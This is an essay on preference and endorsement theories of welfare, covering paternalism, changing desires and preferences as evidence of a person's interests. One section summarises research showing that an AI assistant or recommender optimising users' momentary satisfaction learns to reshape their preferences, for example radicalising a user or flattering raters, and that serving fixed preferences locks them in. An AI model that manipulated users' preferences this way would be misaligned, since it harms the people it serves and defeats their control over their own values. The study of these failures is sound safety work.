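Hurka and Arneson go further and argue that a government can improve people's lives by mild coercion that removes worthless options. A person who loses these options still chooses among the rest, and may fully endorse what she chooses. Sládeček objects that they overlook the difference between pressure from family or friends and state coercion, which is much harder to justify. This is a reasonable worry about state power, but it doesn't show that the person fails to benefit, which is what Dworkin's argument needs.

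Sládeček himself accepts much non-coercive support. In his example, a council can build running paths and do nothing for people who prefer to watch television. Those people may accept the policy as fair without wanting to run, and they have no good ground for complaint. The example shows that people can endorse a policy without endorsing the activity it supports, a distinction the argument tends to obscure.

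### An education she didn't want

The third premise is easiest to test on a single life. Suppose Nadia, at sixteen, wants to leave school and work in her aunt's shop. The law and her parents keep her at school until she is eighteen, and she resents it. At thirty she is a geologist and is very glad she had to stay.

Much of what school did for Nadia was to qualify her for work that she now values. The endorsement requirement does not apply to means, so even someone who fully accepts the first premise can say that the coercion was good for her. But suppose that the lessons were also worth having for their own sake, and that at seventeen she saw no value in them. Whether they made her life better in that respect depends on whether her later endorsement is enough or she had to endorse them at the time.

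Dworkin allowed later endorsement to count. He discussed a child whose parents force him to take piano lessons, and who later agrees that the lessons made his life better. This is sensible in the child's case, but it weakens the argument considerably. Whether the coercion benefits him then depends on whether he will later endorse the lessons, and parents can sometimes predict that quite well.

Wilkinson argues that the requirement cannot give sensible results for people who change their minds. Suppose that at sixty Nadia joins a sect that despises secular learning and decides that her schooling was a waste. It would be odd if this meant that lessons that had benefited her for thirty years had never benefited her at all. Treating her latest opinion as decisive is also unwise, because judgement can decline. Wilkinson cites Parfit's example of poets who become worse critics of their own work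 as they age.

Plant is more sympathetic to late revisions. He describes a man who spent his student days at parties, was happy and very satisfied with his life at the time, and suffered no ill effects. In old age, the man becomes rather puritanical and concludes that his life was going badly then. Plant sees it as part of the charm of letting people judge their own lives that they can change the verdict later. But the student was just as sincere as the old man, and the requirement gives no reason to believe one rather than the other. (The next section takes up the more general problem of preferences that change.)

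Even if Nadia never changes her mind again, her endorsement cannot show that keeping her at school made her life better. If the law had let her leave at sixteen, she might have been running the shop at thirty and been equally glad that nobody stopped her. Dworkin could compare the two lives by their quality, because he never thought that endorsement was sufficient, but someone who relies on endorsement alone has no basis for comparing them.

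### Manufactured endorsement

Dworkin thought that someone's endorsement is not genuine if he has been hypnotised or frightened into it. As Clayton explains the condition, the person must change his mind by reflecting on the comparative merits of different ways of living. Clayton adds that even subsidies should not be so large that they prevent people from thinking properly about the choice.

This condition distinguishes between two schools Nadia might have attended. At the first, teachers show her what geologists and shopkeepers do and encourage her to argue with them. At the second, teachers punish doubt until she has none. She may become equally enthusiastic about her education at either school, but only at the first would her enthusiasm be strong evidence that the education suited her.

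The condition also applies to people whose surroundings push them away from education. Sládeček imagines a community that threatens to expel girls who continue their studies, or warns them that they will never find a husband. Some of the girls come to endorse becoming housewives. He thinks the state may show them other ways of living and press the community to change. But if a girl knows that she could stay at school and enter a range of professions, and still chooses the traditional role after thinking about it, penalising her choice would undermine her autonomy.

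It is less clear whether the history of an endorsement matters in itself. Wilkinson mentions George Sher's suggestion that whether an endorsement is genuine depends on whether the person now responds to reasons. If Nadia went to the second school but later learned to question what it taught her, and still values her education, her endorsement seems genuine despite how it began. People who never learn to question anything are less likely to pass this test, which is probably right. But if coercion can lead to an endorsement that passes, coercion and genuine endorsement are compatible, and the third premise is false as a general claim. It is still true that some ways of making people agree with us destroy the value of their agreement.

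Dworkin's argument therefore does not show that critical paternalism must fail, but rejecting the argument does not make paternalism acceptable either. Arneson thinks hard paternalism (overriding a person's own values for her good) can be justified in principle, but he gives several reasons for restraint. Autonomy is itself a valuable part of life, states often cannot improve people's lives in this way, and paternalistic policies can stigmatise the people they are supposed to help. *From Subjectivism and Pure Objectivism to Conditional Objectivism* objects that his objective list cannot support all this restraint unless people's own attitudes matter more to their welfare than he allows. But a theory of welfare may not need to support all of it, since some reasons not to interfere with someone may have nothing to do with what is good for her.

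### Wanting to have a desire

Preference theorists have their own reason to be interested in endorsement, because people often have desires they would rather not have. In his 1971 paper "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person", Harry Frankfurt described an unwilling addict, who wants a drug but also wants not to be moved by that desire. Frankfurt called a desire about one's own desires a second-order desire. He was writing about free will, not welfare, but a preference theorist can borrow the idea and count only the desires that a person wants to have. The addict then gets no benefit from taking the drug, however strong his craving.

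Gary Watson raised the standard objection to Frankfurt in 1975. A second-order desire is just another desire, and it is unclear why being *about* a desire should give it special authority. If the addict's craving must be endorsed by a higher desire, that higher desire would seem to need endorsement too, and so on without end. Frankfurt replied that a person can commit herself decisively to one of her desires, which ends the series because she sees no further question to ask. People may make up their minds this way, but a decisive commitment does not show that they have decided well.

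Second-order desires can also be the defective ones. A man who loves dancing, for example, might wish he had no desire to dance because his strict upbringing taught him to be ashamed of it. If only the desires he approves of count towards his welfare, an evening's dancing that he thoroughly enjoys does him no good, because of his upbringing rather than anything wrong with dancing.

Many people never consider which desires they want to have. A gardener may love her garden for fifty years without asking whether she wants to love it. A baby or a dog probably can't ask this, but each can clearly be better or worse off. One repair is to count every desire except those that the person wants *not* to have. The gardener and the dog then benefit from getting what they want, even without second-order desires, while the unwilling addict still doesn't. The repair doesn't solve the dancer's case, because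 he does want to be rid of his desire.

### Desires about one's whole life

Parfit suggested another way to deal with unwanted cravings, including that of his own imagined addict. He called a desire global if it is about one's whole life or some part of it considered as a whole, and local otherwise. If only global desires matter, a man can satisfy a craving every morning and still have a worse life because he does not want to live as an addict. The theory also fits the struggling artist, who has many frustrated desires for money and comfort but wants above all to live as a painter.

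Plant argues that this theory is the same as the life-satisfaction theory, on which a person's welfare consists in her judgement of how her life is going overall. He thinks the only way to judge one's life as a whole is to compare how it is going with how one wants it to go. If he is right, the two theories have the same faults.

The first fault Plant describes is "automaximisation". If a person has the authority to decide how well her life is going, she can make it go as well as possible just by deciding that it does. Any reason will do, such as her having a philosophy degree or Paris being the capital of France. He reports that he has decided to judge his own life this way, as an easy precaution in case the theory is true.

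This is a serious problem for the life-satisfaction theory, but less so for Parfit's. A woman who wants to spend her life as a painter cannot satisfy that desire by announcing that she has satisfied it, just as she cannot satisfy a desire to go to Tahiti by deciding that she is there. Plant makes the point about Tahiti when he defends local desires, and it seems to apply equally to global ones. She could automaximise only by changing what she wants, and few people can make themselves want nothing from life except that Paris be the capital of France. The objection therefore suggests that the two theories are not identical. It still has some force against Parfit's theory, because people can gradually lower their global desires, as the previous section described.

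Plant's second objection is that too few beings would have any welfare. Dogs feel pain and have likes and dislikes, but they presumably have no view about how their lives should go as a whole. If only such views matter, setting a dog on fire does not make it worse off, because it has no level of welfare to lower. The objection applies fully to Parfit's version, and it extends to babies and people with severe cognitive disabilities.

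One response is to ask what the dog would want for its life if it could think about such things. Plant answers that a dog with that ability would be a very different creature, so its opinion would apply to its own life and not to the actual dog's. And if we may imagine a dog with that ability, we could also imagine Mount Everest with it and ask what the mountain would want.

Another response is that welfare depends on happiness in animals and on global desires in people. Plant objects that one of our ancestors must have been the first who could judge her life as a whole, although her parents' minds were only slightly simpler than hers. The theory implies that her welfare consisted in something entirely different from theirs. This objection is weaker than the one about the dog, because the ability probably developed gradually and a theorist could say that its importance to welfare grew gradually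 too. But the theorist would still have to explain why happiness, which was enough to make our earlier ancestors' lives good, should stop mattering in itself once a creature can form a plan.

Parfit's restriction also excludes much that seems to benefit people who do have plans. A thirsty hiker wants a drink of water, and her views about her life as a whole may be irrelevant to that desire. Counting both local and global desires would avoid this result, but the addict's daily cravings would then count again. Plant concludes that a preference theorist may do better to accept the implausible verdict about the addict than to restrict the theory to global desires.

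### Satisfaction that is informed and autonomous

In *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996), L. W. Sumner holds that a person's life goes well for her when she is satisfied with it, but only if her satisfaction is authentic, meaning informed and autonomous. By Plant's account, the satisfaction of a woman living "in ignorant bliss with a faithless partner" is not informed if she would be very dissatisfied on learning the truth. To be autonomous, a person's satisfaction must be her own, formed in the normal way and without manipulation.

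The information requirement deals well with the experience machine, since people on the machine are satisfied only because they believe things that aren't true. But, as with the informed-desire theory, some information would change a person's attitude without correcting any mistake, so Sumner needs to say which information counts. If he counted whatever information bears on how well the person's life is really going, he would be assuming the independent standard that his theory is meant to do without.

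The autonomy requirement explains what is wrong in the case of the girl whom a cult raised to serve its leader. She may be entirely satisfied, but the satisfaction is the cult's work. Yet Sumner does not think that a bad origin always disqualifies an attitude. Wilkinson notes that, for Sumner, people can come to endorse something genuinely even after indoctrination. This is more plausible than a rule that looks only at origins, since everyone acquires some values before being able to question them. It does mean that we cannot settle whether the girl's satisfaction is authentic by finding out who put it there. We would have to know whether she could now give it up if she saw good reason to, and she may never have had the chance to find out. (A later section considers whether an AI system could use a test of this kind.)

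## Preferences that change over time

At seventeen Nadia wanted to leave school, and at thirty she was glad that she had stayed. A preference theorist has to say which of these attitudes counts. The same problem arises with much less important preferences. Heathwood imagines wanting for years to go skydiving on his fortieth birthday, but as the day approaches his interests change and he becomes strongly averse to jumping. It seems better for him to stay at home, however long he had wanted to jump. But he might regret staying at home for years afterwards, and in that case perhaps he should have forced himself to jump.

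### A birthday present

Richard Brandt thought that changing desires were the "fundamental difficulty" for preference theories. In *Two Concepts of Utility* (Brandt 1982), a father is choosing between a Greek lexicon and a ten-speed bicycle for his son's twentieth birthday. Brandt supposes that the father knows how strong his son's desires are at every moment of the son's life. From six to eighteen, the son's desire for a bicycle has a strength of 10, and he doesn't want a lexicon at all. From nineteen until some time after his birthday, his desire for the lexicon has a strength of 15 and his desire for the bicycle has a strength of 5. Then his desire for the lexicon falls to 1, while his desire for the bicycle stays at 5.

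The following totals add up these strengths year by year, assuming that the son loses interest in Greek at twenty-one and dies at eighty.

| Desires that count | Lexicon | Bicycle |
|---|---|---|
| All those of his life | 89 | 435 |
| Those from the birthday on | 74 | 300 |
| Those on the birthday only | 15 | 5 |

The bicycle has the higher total unless the father counts only what his son wants on the day. Brandt finds the larger totals artificial because they depend on how long the son wanted something, including years when he never thought about it.

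Brandt sees no obvious reason for a preference theorist to ignore past desires, although doing so seems sensible, since what a boy wanted at eight is no guide to what to give him at twenty. A hedonist has a reason, because nothing we do now can make anyone's past happier. But we can still satisfy past desires if a desire is satisfied whenever the thing wanted happens. Brandt borrows a case from Parfit and Griffin about a convinced sceptic who for most of his life wants nobody to call a priest when he is dying. On his deathbed he weakens, as he had feared he would, and asks for one. Some people will be uncomfortable with simply sending for the priest.

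Ignoring future desires also causes problems. A couple may badly want an expensive wedding, both when they plan it and on the day, and then wish for decades that they had spent the money on something durable. But later desires can't always take priority either. Brandt doubts that it is a mistake to give a man something he enjoys for most of his life, even if he comes to wish near the end that he had lived austerely.

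Brandt concluded that "the despised happiness theory" might not be so bad after all, since it counts only the regret that people actually feel. He also suggested that preference theorists could limit their theory to cases where desires are fairly stable, which would include most gifts. But a theory of what welfare *is* must still apply to people when they change their minds, whereas someone who treats preferences only as evidence of welfare can say that unstable ones are poor evidence.

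### Rules for past and future desires

The philosopher R. M. Hare proposed counting only desires about the time at which a person has them. This includes what the skydiver wants now for the present and what he will want later for that later time, but not what he wanted years ago for his fortieth birthday. Under this rule, he should stay at home. Heathwood's version of the simple theory has much the same condition, which is how it deals with the haircutting machine.

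Hare's rule also excludes the skydiver's later wish that he had jumped. Heathwood thinks this may exclude too much, and suggests that perhaps we should ignore only desires about the future. He argues that a person can't yet experience the satisfaction of a desire about the future, but is often aware that a desire about the present or past is satisfied. Hare can explain part of this proposal's appeal. Regret is unpleasant, so a man who spends years regretting his decision wants, at the time, not to feel that way, and this desire counts under Hare's rule. The two proposals then differ mainly over regrets that hardly trouble the person.

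Parfit noticed that some desires are conditional on their own persistence, meaning that we want them satisfied only if we still have them when the time comes. The skydiver presumably wanted to jump only if he still felt like it, so his old desire lapses. Wishes about one's own burial aren't conditional in this way, since nobody makes them on the assumption of still having them when dead. The sceptic's wish is the clearest example of an unconditional desire, because he formed it expecting to weaken. If we ignore only conditional desires, his lifelong wish still counts against calling the priest. This seems to respect what he wanted, but it is less clear that keeping the priest away benefits a frightened, dying man. As Heathwood says of burial wishes, we may have reasons to respect such a wish other than the person's benefit.

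Dorsey (2011), in *Desire-satisfaction and Welfare as Temporal*, asks when a person benefits from having a desire satisfied. He imagines wanting, in January 2010, to climb Mount Everest in 2012. In 2011 he becomes averse to the idea, but someone forces him to climb anyway. On Dorsey's view, getting what one wants is good for a person at the time she wants it, so the climb benefits him in 2010 and not in 2012. This is less strange than it sounds, because events in 2012 can also make a 2010 prediction correct without changing anything that happened in 2010.

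Heathwood suggests that we might care about past benefits when we carry out a dead person's wishes, but only about present and future ones when the skydiver decides. This explains both reactions. However, if we judge a whole life by adding up its benefits, their dates don't affect the total. Forcing a man up Everest could then make his life better overall, if he had once wanted to climb it for long enough.

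### Choices that change the chooser

How a person's preferences change often depends on what she chooses, but these rules treat the change as something that simply happens. Bykvist, in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, considers someone who knows that if she marries she will prefer to be single, and that if she stays single she will prefer to be married.

Bykvist argues that when a person's preferences depend on which life she leads, preference theories threaten to become incoherent if desires determine what is *good* for us and preferences determine what is *better* for us. Suppose a woman would quite like being married if she married, but would like being single more. If she stayed single, she would dislike it. The desires she would have in each life imply that marriage is good for her and single life is bad for her, so marriage must be better, but the preferences she would have if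 she married imply that single life is better.

The philosopher L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some experiences, such as having a first child, teach people something they could not have learned in any other way and also change what they care about. A woman considering motherhood can't compare life with and without a child by imagining both, because she doesn't know what being a mother would be like. She can ask parents whether they are glad they had children. But parenthood shaped the preferences by which they judge, so she faces the same doubt as someone who reads dialysis patients' ratings of life on dialysis. Paul suggested that she might instead choose based on whether she wants to discover what her new life and preferences would be like.

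Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), proposed treating such a choice rather like a group decision, in which a person takes a weighted average of what her past, present and future selves value. Suppose the woman deciding whether to enter a convent now rates convent life at 3 and her present life at 6. If she enters, she will come to rate convent life at 9, and if she doesn't, she will come to rate her present life at 7. Leaving her past selves aside, let w be the weight she gives to her present self.

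Convent: 3w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 6w

Present life: 6w + 7(1 − w) = 7 − w

The two are equal when w is 0.4. She should stay where she is if she gives her present self more weight than that, and enter the convent if she gives it less.

This makes the disagreement precise but doesn't determine what w should be, and Pettigrew leaves people considerable freedom in choosing it. Averaging also requires that a 9 from a contented nun mean the same as a 9 from the woman she used to be, which is nearly as hard to establish as it would be for two different people. The more weight she gives to her later self, the more reason she has to become someone who is easily pleased.

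### When an adviser can cause the change

That last problem is worse if somebody else chooses for her and gets credit for how satisfied she ends up. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget all that and order fast food. Her first request was plainly meant to hold even if she changed her mind, so Parfit's distinction gives it some weight.

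But suppose the developers trained the assistant to maximize Alice's future satisfaction. During training, it might learn that soothing her worries about her health produces more satisfaction than constantly encouraging her to eat vegetables. It would then help her stop caring, and she would be truly satisfied. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of the paper, had warned in 2019 that AI systems built to satisfy people's future preferences would try to make those preferences easier to satisfy.

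AI researchers usually represent a decision problem as a Markov decision process, which consists of the states the world can be in, the actions available, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward function that scores each step. The AI system looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total score. Carroll and colleagues add a set of "cognitive states" that the person can be in, each with its own reward function. A cognitive state includes anything that affects the person's evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can affect which cognitive state the person is in next.

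Two of a person's reward functions may score the same step differently. Carroll and colleagues call a problem *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is optimal under every reward function the person could come to have. Someone then has to decide which of the person's evaluations should count, whereas in an unambiguous problem the system can follow a policy that is optimal under all of them.

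Their main example is Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories. At each step, an AI system can show him conspiracy content or do nothing. The content makes him a conspiracy theorist or keeps him one. If the system does nothing, he goes back to how he was. His scores are as follows.

| | The system does nothing | The system shows him the content |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was | +10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | +100 |

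Before becoming a conspiracy theorist, Bob gives a total score of 100 to doing nothing for all ten steps and −1,000 to showing the content for all ten. After becoming one, he gives −1,000 to doing nothing and 1,000 to showing the content. No policy is best by both sets of scores, so the problem is normatively ambiguous.

Suppose we score each step by the preferences Bob has at that step. The first piece of content scores −100 because he hates it, but every later piece scores +100. Over n steps, showing him the content gives −100 + 100(n − 1), while doing nothing gives 10n. Doing nothing is ahead after two steps, by 20 to 0, but showing him the content is ahead after three, by 100 to 30, and after ten, by 800 to 100. A system that maximizes Bob's satisfaction as he feels it at each step will therefore turn him into a conspiracy theorist whenever it plans at least three steps ahead.

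Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result about people who can change only once and can't change back. If the system can get a higher average score per step after changing the person than it could without changing them, and it looks far enough ahead, then every optimal policy changes the person. It doesn't matter how much the person hates the change at first, because that loss happens only once, while the gains keep accumulating.

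Scoring each step by the person's preferences at that time is essentially Hare's rule. The rule worked well for the skydiver because nobody was trying to change his mind. If an adviser follows it, Bob's objection to becoming a conspiracy theorist stops counting once he becomes one.

A committed preference theorist could accept the result because, if the numbers are right, Bob does get far more of what he wants. Heathwood accepts something similar about the woman who is delighted with her haircutting machine. Carroll and colleagues answer that this assumes we can add up scores over time and compare those of earlier and later selves. Someone might reply that if Bob really minded, he would have given the content a score low enough to outweigh all his later gains. But if he may adjust his scores to get the outcome he wants, so may the conspiracy theorist, and each could endlessly change his scores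 to outweigh the other's.

Informed-preference theorists have a better answer in Bob's case, since his new preferences presumably rest on false beliefs. They have more trouble with someone whose tastes change without any factual mistake.

### Serving the original preferences

One alternative is to score every step by the person's initial preferences. The system then gains nothing by making Bob like conspiracy theories, because his initial preferences still score each piece of content at −100, so it leaves him alone.

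But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it will show him the content forever. Even if he somehow stopped being one and no longer wanted the content, the system would keep showing it to him until he relapsed. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. Relearning his preferences from time to time may not help, because he will keep asking for the content as long as it keeps him a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues also imagine Charlie, whose therapy chatbot learned his preferences while he endorsed unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot may encourage these patterns even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

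*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) simulates a more gradual version. Each simulated user has a personal assistant that stores a model of the user's past values. Continued use pulls the user's values back towards this model, while other people pull them towards the values of those around them. The researchers built the assistant's pull into the simulation, so it can help to explore the consequences of lock-in but is not evidence that real assistants cause it. (A later section looks at experiments on how chatbots affect people's preferences.)

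Serving someone's original preferences doesn't even guarantee that those preferences will stay the same. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from Parfit about Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. Left to himself, he wouldn't pursue it. An assistant that serves his original ambition will push him into poetry, and once he is a poet he will hate it. The assistant will keep him writing, even though he now scores every step at −10. The original Derek would approve, since he never wanted poetry for the sake of happiness. But it is hard to believe that the assistant is doing him good by holding him to an ambition he has lost.

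### Eight objectives compared

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that an AI system might have when preferences can change. The third column of the table gives the best policy for Bob if he isn't yet a conspiracy theorist.

| Objective | Evaluations that count | What happens to Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those he has at each step | The system changes him | Favours making people easier to satisfy |
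| Final reward | Those he has at the end | The system changes him | Ignores his earlier objections |
| Initial reward | Those he has at the start | It leaves him alone | Can lock in bad preferences |
| Natural shifts reward | Those he would have had without the system | It leaves him alone | Can't help him to develop better preferences than those; still makes Derek a poet |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those he has at each step, but the system may not alter how they develop | It leaves him alone | Often permits little except inaction |
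| Myopic reward | Those he has now, looking one step ahead | It leaves him alone | Overlooks delayed harm |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designers consider correct | It depends on the set | Someone must know which set is correct |
| ParetoUD | All those he could come to have | It leaves him alone | Often permits only inaction |

Some existing systems are trained on objectives similar to the ones that do badly here. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximize clicks over time come close to optimizing real-time reward, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. They compare standard chatbot training on human ratings to final reward, since people rate an answer after reading it. An answer that flatters or misleads people may get a better rating by changing how they judge it.

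Making a recommender system look only one step ahead may stop it from carrying out long plans to change people, but it will then choose clickbait every time. Clickbait gets more engagement at first but leaves users disillusioned with the recommendations, so a system that looks further ahead can learn to avoid it.

The researchers' own proposal, ParetoUD, allows a policy only if it scores at least as well as doing nothing under every reward function the person could come to have. Among the policies that pass, it selects one that no other can improve on under one of these reward functions without scoring worse under another. A tutor could change a pupil's tastes under this rule if the pupil would approve of the change by both her old tastes and her new ones. But an objection from a single possible self is enough to rule out a policy, which can leave the system with nothing it may do. This happens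 with Bob, because his original self objects to any conspiracy content.

Doing nothing is the right result for Bob, and five of the eight objectives produce it. The same result is a problem for Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her couch. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want that now, but once she has energy she will want the nudges, even for times when she is tired. Carroll and colleagues give Diana the same scores as Bob, so the five objectives that leave Bob alone also leave Diana on the couch. Optimizing real-time or final reward gets Diana exercising but turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

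No rule based only on the scores and how preferences change can treat the two cases differently. Many people will think that the trainer should nudge Diana, although she might reasonably want to be left in peace. If they are right, the reason must be something the model leaves out. Perhaps exercise is good for people, as an objective-list theorist could say. Or perhaps Diana can still weigh reasons for and against exercising, whereas Bob has lost some of his ability to question what he reads.

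Carroll and colleagues conclude that each objective either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be useful. Their examples are simple and use numbers they chose themselves, so they show that each objective can fail but not how often it would. The model also assumes we can say what would happen if the system did nothing, which is hard for a recommender that has to show people something. The researchers are still cautiously optimistic, because people generally manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of changing selves.

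### Which changes to respect

Later work has mostly tried to add what the scores leave out. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) builds on the model and proposes limits, described in a later section, on how far a system may change people's preferences. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) examines which preferences an AI system should follow when people's moral preferences shift over time. It distinguishes legitimate changes, such as those that come from reflection, from changes that a system should perhaps ignore. It suggests giving earlier and later answers different weights when the change is legitimate, and using training methods that tolerate noise when the variation is random. To choose between these methods, developers would have to know why someone's answers changed, which the answers alone may not show.

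People also have preferences about being influenced. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed AI that pushes a position and tries to influence its users. Some wanted to make their own decisions, and others wanted AI to be impartial. As Carroll and colleagues acknowledge, the model can't directly represent such a preference, because its reward functions score the system's actions, not changes in preferences. Bob can give conspiracy content a score of −100, but he can't say that he would mind becoming someone who likes it. If he could, a system would have a reason not to change him, regardless of how satisfied he would be afterwards. It would still have to decide how long to respect that wish if he later withdrew it.

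## When a preference is evidence of a person's interests

On the evidential view, Bob's new enthusiasm for conspiracy theories is poor evidence of what is good for him, because it came from a system whose score depended on it. Anyone who holds this view has to explain which preferences are better evidence than Bob's.

Suppose Arthur, who is seventy-nine and lives alone in a house with steep stairs, tells his daughter that he would rather move to a flat in a retirement village. She wants to know whether moving would be better for him. She has no theory of welfare, and she doesn't think his preference settles the question, but it is surely some evidence.

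### Hausman and McPherson's conditions

In *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, Hausman and McPherson (2009) set two conditions for treating people's preferences as evidence of their interests: people must be trying to benefit themselves and must be good judges of how to do it. In *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, Hersch finds three conditions in Hausman's later version of the account: the person has true beliefs about the available options, she is competent to judge which would be good for her, and her choice aims at her own good. If all three hold, her preference for A over B is good but fallible evidence that A is better for her.

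Any of the conditions can fail while the others hold. In Hersch's examples, a person may drink something without knowing that it contains arsenic, or may feel so low that she misjudges whether dying would be good for her. A mildly hungry person may give her sandwich to a starving stranger, knowing that she would be better off eating it. On Hersch's account, the third condition also fails for a smoker who knows she would be better off if she quit but lacks the willpower. Neither giving away the sandwich nor smoking is evidence of what is better for the person who chose it.

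Arthur meets the conditions if he knows what the flat costs and what living there involves, can judge how well that life would suit him, and wants to move for his own sake rather than to stop his daughter worrying.

### Doing without a theory of welfare

Hausman and McPherson wanted to defend cost-benefit analysis, in which economists value a policy by what people would pay for it. The method takes willingness to pay as a sign of preference and measures welfare by whether people's preferences are satisfied. But people also pay for things out of altruism or by mistake, so Hausman and McPherson conclude that welfare is not preference satisfaction. This seems to mean that cost-benefit analysis is based on an error.

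They reply that economists only need preferences to be evidence of welfare, and can leave it to philosophers to say what welfare is. Hedonists and objective-list theorists can both accept that preferences are evidence of welfare, because people who know their options and are looking after themselves tend to choose what they will enjoy, and also things like health and friendship.

On this defence, there is little reason to satisfy preferences that aren't good evidence of welfare, and Hausman (2012) accepts this consequence in *Why Satisfy Preferences?*. If Arthur wants to move only because he has misread the brochure, his daughter has hardly any reason to help him move. That doesn't mean she may stop him, since the house is his to sell. Hersch similarly notes that a government might have reason to do what its citizens want because they elected it, whether or not doing so would be good for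 them.

### How reliable is reliable enough?

Hausman and McPherson's claim is hard to deny, partly because it is nearly true by definition. A good judge of his own interests tends to recognise what is better for him, and if he is also trying to get what is better for him, he will tend to prefer it. We need to know how often people are in this position, and how often they are then right about what is better for them.

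Sarch (2015), in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, objects that Hausman and McPherson still need to show that self-interested preferences are either sufficiently reliable evidence of well-being or in some other sense the best evidence we have. Showing one would not establish the other. For example, testimony from a witness who glimpsed a robber from across the street may be the best evidence the police have and still not be good enough to convict anyone.

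Suppose 1,000 people are in Arthur's position, and moving would be better for 500 of them and staying would be better for the other 500. Before we know what one of them prefers, each option is equally likely to be better for that person. Suppose also that the conditions hold for 60% of each group, and that 90% of the people for whom they hold prefer the option that is better for them. The other 40% of each group are as likely to prefer the worse option as the better one.

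Of the 500 people who would be better off moving, 300 meet the conditions, and 270 of those prefer to move. The other 200 toss a coin, so another 100 prefer to move, which makes 370. Of the 500 who would be better off staying, 30 who meet the conditions mistakenly prefer to move, as do 100 who toss a coin, which makes 130. In total, 500 people prefer to move, and 370 of them would be better off moving. If Arthur's daughter has no other evidence, his preference should raise her confidence that moving is better for him from 50% to 74%.

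Now suppose the people who don't meet the conditions talk to a persuasive salesman from the retirement village, and 90% of them come to prefer moving, whether or not moving would be better for them.

| | Coin toss | Salesman |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer moving, and it is better for them | 270 + 100 = 370 | 270 + 180 = 450 |
| Prefer moving, but staying is better for them | 30 + 100 = 130 | 30 + 180 = 210 |
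| Chance that someone who prefers moving is right | 370/500 = 74% | 450/660 ≈ 68% |

The salesman makes a preference for moving weaker evidence of a person's interests, as the fall from 74% to 68% shows, and a preference for staying stronger evidence. Of the 340 people who still prefer to stay after he has spoken to them, 290, or about 85%, are right. He doesn't make people wrong more often overall, since 740 of the 1,000 prefer what is better for them whether or not he speaks to them.

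Steering does more damage when we combine many people's preferences. Suppose a council wants to know whether moving is generally better for people like Arthur, when in fact all of them would be better off staying and only 40% of them meet the conditions. If the rest toss a coin, 34% of the whole group will prefer to move, so the majority will still be right, but if they listen to the salesman, 58% will prefer to move. Random errors tend to cancel out as the council asks more people, but the salesman's influence pushes in the same direction each time, so a larger survey would only make the council more confident of the wrong answer.

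Not all influence is harmful in this way. If a knowledgeable friend talked to everyone who didn't meet the conditions, and persuaded 90% of them to prefer what was better for them, preferences would be right 90% of the time overall. The salesman's influence is harmful because he recommends that everyone move. Adaptation to deprivation can have a similar effect, because it pushes people towards preferring what they already have, whether or not it is good for them.

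The 60% and the 90% are made up, so the calculation doesn't answer Sarch. (The next section looks at attempts to measure how reliable choices are.) It does show that the answer depends on both how often the conditions fail and what goes wrong when they do. How much reliability is enough also depends on the decision. A 74% chance of being right is enough for choosing a sofa, but not for selling a house that Arthur can't buy back.

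### Checking preferences against platitudes

We seem to need to know what people's interests are before we can measure how often they judge them correctly. Hersch argues that this is a problem for anyone who wants to stay neutral about what welfare is, because they have no standard for checking people's judgements.

According to Hersch, Hausman answers that we can rely on platitudes. He concedes that economists need "some notion of what is good for people", but denies that they need a philosophical theory. Nearly everyone agrees, for example, that enjoyment contributes to well-being and that illness diminishes it. Sen's destitute people may say that their lives are going well, but we can tell from platitudes about hunger that they are not good judges of this.

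If platitudes already tell us what is good for people, it is unclear why we should consult their preferences. Hersch suggests a charitable reading. Platitudes cover the easy cases, and we can use these to learn in what kinds of situation people choose well. We can then trust their choices in similar situations that no platitude covers, such as choosing between cotton and polyester school uniforms or deciding whether health insurance should be mandatory. This is like testing a thermometer in ice water and boiling water before using it to measure the temperature of a bath.

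Hersch is willing to grant this step from the easy cases to the hard ones. The main objection is that several measures of welfare can pass the same test and still give conflicting results. We could also judge people's welfare by how satisfied they say they are with their lives. Platitudes count against some of these reports. In one experiment that Hersch cites, people who had just found a dime on a copying machine said they were much happier with their lives as a whole, although everyone agrees a dime makes almost no difference to how well a life is going. But in many other situations, platitudes support relying on people's reports of satisfaction as much as on their choices. If the two then give conflicting results about a policy, Hausman's account gives no reason to rely on the choices rather than the reports.

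One of Hersch's examples is the Easterlin paradox. In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin observed that richer people within a country tend to report being happier, but that the link between income and happiness is much weaker across countries or over time. Other economists dispute this, and he has replied. If he is right, a government that measures welfare by national income will value economic growth much more than one that measures it by reported happiness.

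The example is less damaging to the evidential view than it looks. Hersch treats national income as a measure based on preferences, but people choose things like jobs and pay rises, not their country's national income. Their preferences may be good evidence about the things they choose. If part of the benefit of a pay rise is having more than the neighbours, each person is right to prefer one, even though a rise for everybody would benefit them much less. It would be a mistake to treat a preference about one's own income as evidence about a policy that raises everyone's.

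Hersch's other example comes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his colleagues, who studied patients having colonoscopies. Patients' later judgements of how bad the procedure was barely correlated with how long it lasted (0.03). They correlated much more strongly (0.67) with the average of the pain at its worst moment and the pain during the last three minutes. The patients were judging remembered pain rather than making choices. But in a later experiment, most people chose to hear a longer unpleasant sound over a shorter one when the longer one ended less unpleasantly.

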